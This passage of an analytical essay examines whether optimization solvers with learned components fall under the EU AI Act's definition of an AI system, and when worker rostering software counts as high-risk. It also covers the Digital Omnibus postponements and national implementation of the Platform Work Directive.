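Paragraph 45 also weakens the conclusion. The Commission writes there that these systems adjust themselves to compute faster, not to change their "decision making models" in an intelligent way, and that under these conditions they "may be excluded". In paragraph 42 it had stated without qualification that they fall outside the definition. The Commission adds that the definition should not be applied mechanically and that no list can settle in advance which systems it covers.

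The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a vendor that relies on paragraph 42 risks the court reading the definition differently.

### Objections and a defence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organization, criticized the first version of the guidelines in February 2025 in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The final text of July 2025 still contains the passages the council quoted.

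Its main objection concerns recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The council argues that any one of the three is enough. A model that learned a search strategy from data meets that condition, so the Commission cannot accept that the model infers and still call its work basic data processing. This reading of the recital seems right, and a court could well adopt it.

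The council's second objection is to the Commission's suggestion that long use of a technique indicates basic data processing. It calls this reasoning "bizarre" because how long people have used a technique should be irrelevant. In a solver, the ordinary pseudocost rule for choosing splits would easily pass this test, while a graph network that imitates strong branching probably would not, although both affect only the order of the search.

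The two critics also disagree about what paragraph 42 covers. It mentions linear and logistic regression, and Norton Rose Fulbright's lawyers thought this might take regression models for credit scoring out of the Act. The ICCL reads the same sentence as covering regression only when it serves optimization, so a regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit stays within the Act. The ICCL's reading fits paragraph 45 better, since such a model makes the decision instead of speeding one up.

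In an assessment on the legal news site Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters finds the exclusion "odd" because many AI tools do nothing except solve optimization problems. Linklaters doubts that the exclusion matters much, though, because the Act puts heavy duties on a few uses, and the software in those uses will often clearly be AI.

The Data Protection Report suggests that the exclusion may exist because the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet, and not at well-established methods. A better argument for excluding solvers is that rules designed for software that judges people would create a good deal of paperwork for the makers of a learned branching rule or a small scaling model and protect hardly anyone.

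That argument works only for components that leave the solver's proof for the full problem intact. But the Commission based its distinction on whether a component's purpose is to speed up a computation, and an unchecked filter has that purpose too.

### A branching rule and a filter

A learned branching rule is the easiest case and would most likely fall outside the definition of an AI system. It is plainly a "search strategy", and a bad one normally only slows the solver. Some doubt remains for large neural networks, because the Commission bases the exclusion on a "limited capacity to analyse patterns" and elsewhere names deep learning as an AI technique. A deadline adds a little more doubt, because a bad rule could then also worsen the plan.

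The filter that deletes routes before the solve is harder to classify. Its maker can argue that it only accelerates an established method, as paragraph 42 describes. But the filter fails the performance condition on the morning with the small van, and it limits which plans the solver can choose, which looks more like changing the decision than computing it faster. If the solver tests each deletion or restores the deleted routes before it finishes, these objections no longer apply and the filter belongs with the branching rule. The guidelines don't distinguish between the two kinds of filter, although the difference is easy to state and an engineer can check it.

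For a parcel company, it matters very little whether the filter counts as an AI system. The Act does not list assigning addresses to vans as a high-risk use. If the filter did count, the company's main duty would be the general one to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements. The company could therefore spend years using a filter that makes every route 5% longer than necessary without breaking the Act.

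The same technique raises different concerns when the options it deletes affect people. Suppose a rostering program has too many pairings of driver and shift to consider, so a filter trained on past rosters removes the unlikely ones. Because one driver turned down several Sunday shifts last winter, the filter removes all of that driver's Sunday pairings. The solver then proves that the roster is optimal among the remaining pairings, but the driver is no longer offered Sunday shifts.

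### When a learned cost decides who gets which shift

Rostering can also use a learned cost, where a model predicts how well each worker would do in each shift and the solver picks the roster with the best predicted total. Paragraph 42 is a weak defence here, because the prediction is the reason one person gets the better shift. A model that only forecasts how many parcels each district will receive is closer to the satellite example.

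Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a law firm's summary, lists three groups of uses in managing workers: making decisions that affect the terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits; and monitoring or evaluating performance.

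The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) include an example of a high-risk system that closely resembles a solver with learned costs. A retail or logistics company has a scheduler that takes in punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and ratings. An "optimiser" ranks the workers for each slot and gives the most important shifts to the best performers. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less variable pay.

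What the model takes as input largely decides the matter, as the Commission's other examples show:

| What the software uses to allocate work | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Availability that workers entered themselves | Not high-risk |
| A permit the job requires, such as a forklift licence | Not high-risk |
| Distance to the delivery address | Generally not high-risk |
| Punctuality, ratings or refused offers | High-risk |
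| Productivity that the software infers about a person | High-risk |

Predicted stop times could reflect either neutral facts about the job or inferences about the worker. A model that predicts four minutes at an address because the building has no lift uses a neutral fact about the job. A model that predicts four minutes for one driver and three for another, based on their past speed, infers their productivity. The solver receives a list of numbers in both cases, so an inspector would have to examine the model that produced them. The Commission also does not accept seemingly neutral criteria that stand in for nationality or ethnicity, as a worker's home district might.

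The Commission's draft excludes everyday decisions such as when a lunch break falls within a shift, provided the total break stays the same, but a significant change to someone's regular hours could affect the terms of work. The European Commission also describes, on its information platform for the Act, software that tells food couriers where it expects high demand. This software is not high-risk, because couriers can ignore the suggestion, the delivery platform keeps no record of who does, and ignoring it doesn't reduce their later work.

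Vendors have few ways to avoid the classification. If a vendor sells the prediction model and the solver as separate products, the European Commission would still judge the combination as a single system if the joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Having a manager approve each roster does not change the classification. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as a model of each worker's reliability does.

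By this logic, the Sunday filter is probably high-risk too. It allocates shifts based on past refusals, which the Commission counts as behaviour, and its maker could hardly present it as just an accelerator. A branching rule inside the same scheduler would matter much less.

### What a high-risk label would require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act. A provider that trains a model for such a system must use training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria. If the system involves no training, the criteria apply only to the testing data. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies.

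The data rule is the most relevant of these to distribution shift. A vendor that trained a rostering model on one warehouse with fixed hours, then sold it to companies with night shifts, would find it hard to argue that its data were suitable. But the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A fair roster that costs 5% too much creates none of these risks, so an inspector has no particular reason to look for the extra cost.

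Another duty could apply to solver makers. A company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Commercial vendors disclose little about how their solvers search, so a rostering company could use this duty to ask whether any learned part deletes options. Tools published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, which probably includes SCIP, but this exemption matters little because anyone can read SCIP's code.

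### Dates and amendments

The high-risk duties for rostering software do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonized standard, on quality management.

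The Omnibus did not change the definition of an AI system, so it did not settle the dispute over paragraph 42. In autumn 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page still referred readers to its guidelines on the definition. The guidelines on high-risk systems remained a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

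The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Under the European Union's new text, systems that serve only "performance optimisation", without any safety aspect, do not count as safety components. This exemption does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. In software that decides which power plants run, a learned filter that deletes the cheapest schedule makes customers pay more but puts nobody in danger. A learned constraint that overstates what a power line can carry might cause a blackout, so the exemption would probably not apply. The placement of the learned component therefore affects its legal treatment as well as the solver's proof.

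Older systems have a grace period. The Data Protection Report, writing about the original dates, noted that a system already on the market could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely unless someone substantially modified it or a public authority used it. The Omnibus kept the grace period and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, clarified its scope. If retraining a model on recent rosters counted as a substantial modification, a vendor could avoid the new duties by leaving an outdated model in place. That would make distribution shift more likely in the systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

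### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers the same software when companies such as food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms use it. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes the directive's rules on "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps assign work or make decisions about workers. People who work through a platform gain the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

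These rights depend on what the software decides, not on whether it is an AI system. The directive applies to a delivery platform that allocates evening slots with an exact solver and hand-written priorities, just as it would to one that uses a neural network. A platform could not avoid the directive by arguing that its learned filter only speeds up the solver.

The directive closes the gap that paragraph 42 leaves open for couriers. It does not cover a warehouse company that schedules its own employees, so the AI Act's definition still matters for those employees. The rights it grants also depend on someone noticing a problem. A courier cannot easily contest a slot that a filter removed before anyone saw it, and a human reviewer will also miss it unless the review starts from the slots and couriers that existed before the filter ran.

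About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The directive binds member states, and companies generally have to follow its rules only once a state writes them into its own law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and 23 of the 27 states missed it, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it, and the fourth was apparently Lithuania. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch urged governments to act. About half of the states without a law were debating one at the time, and France was still drafting its own.
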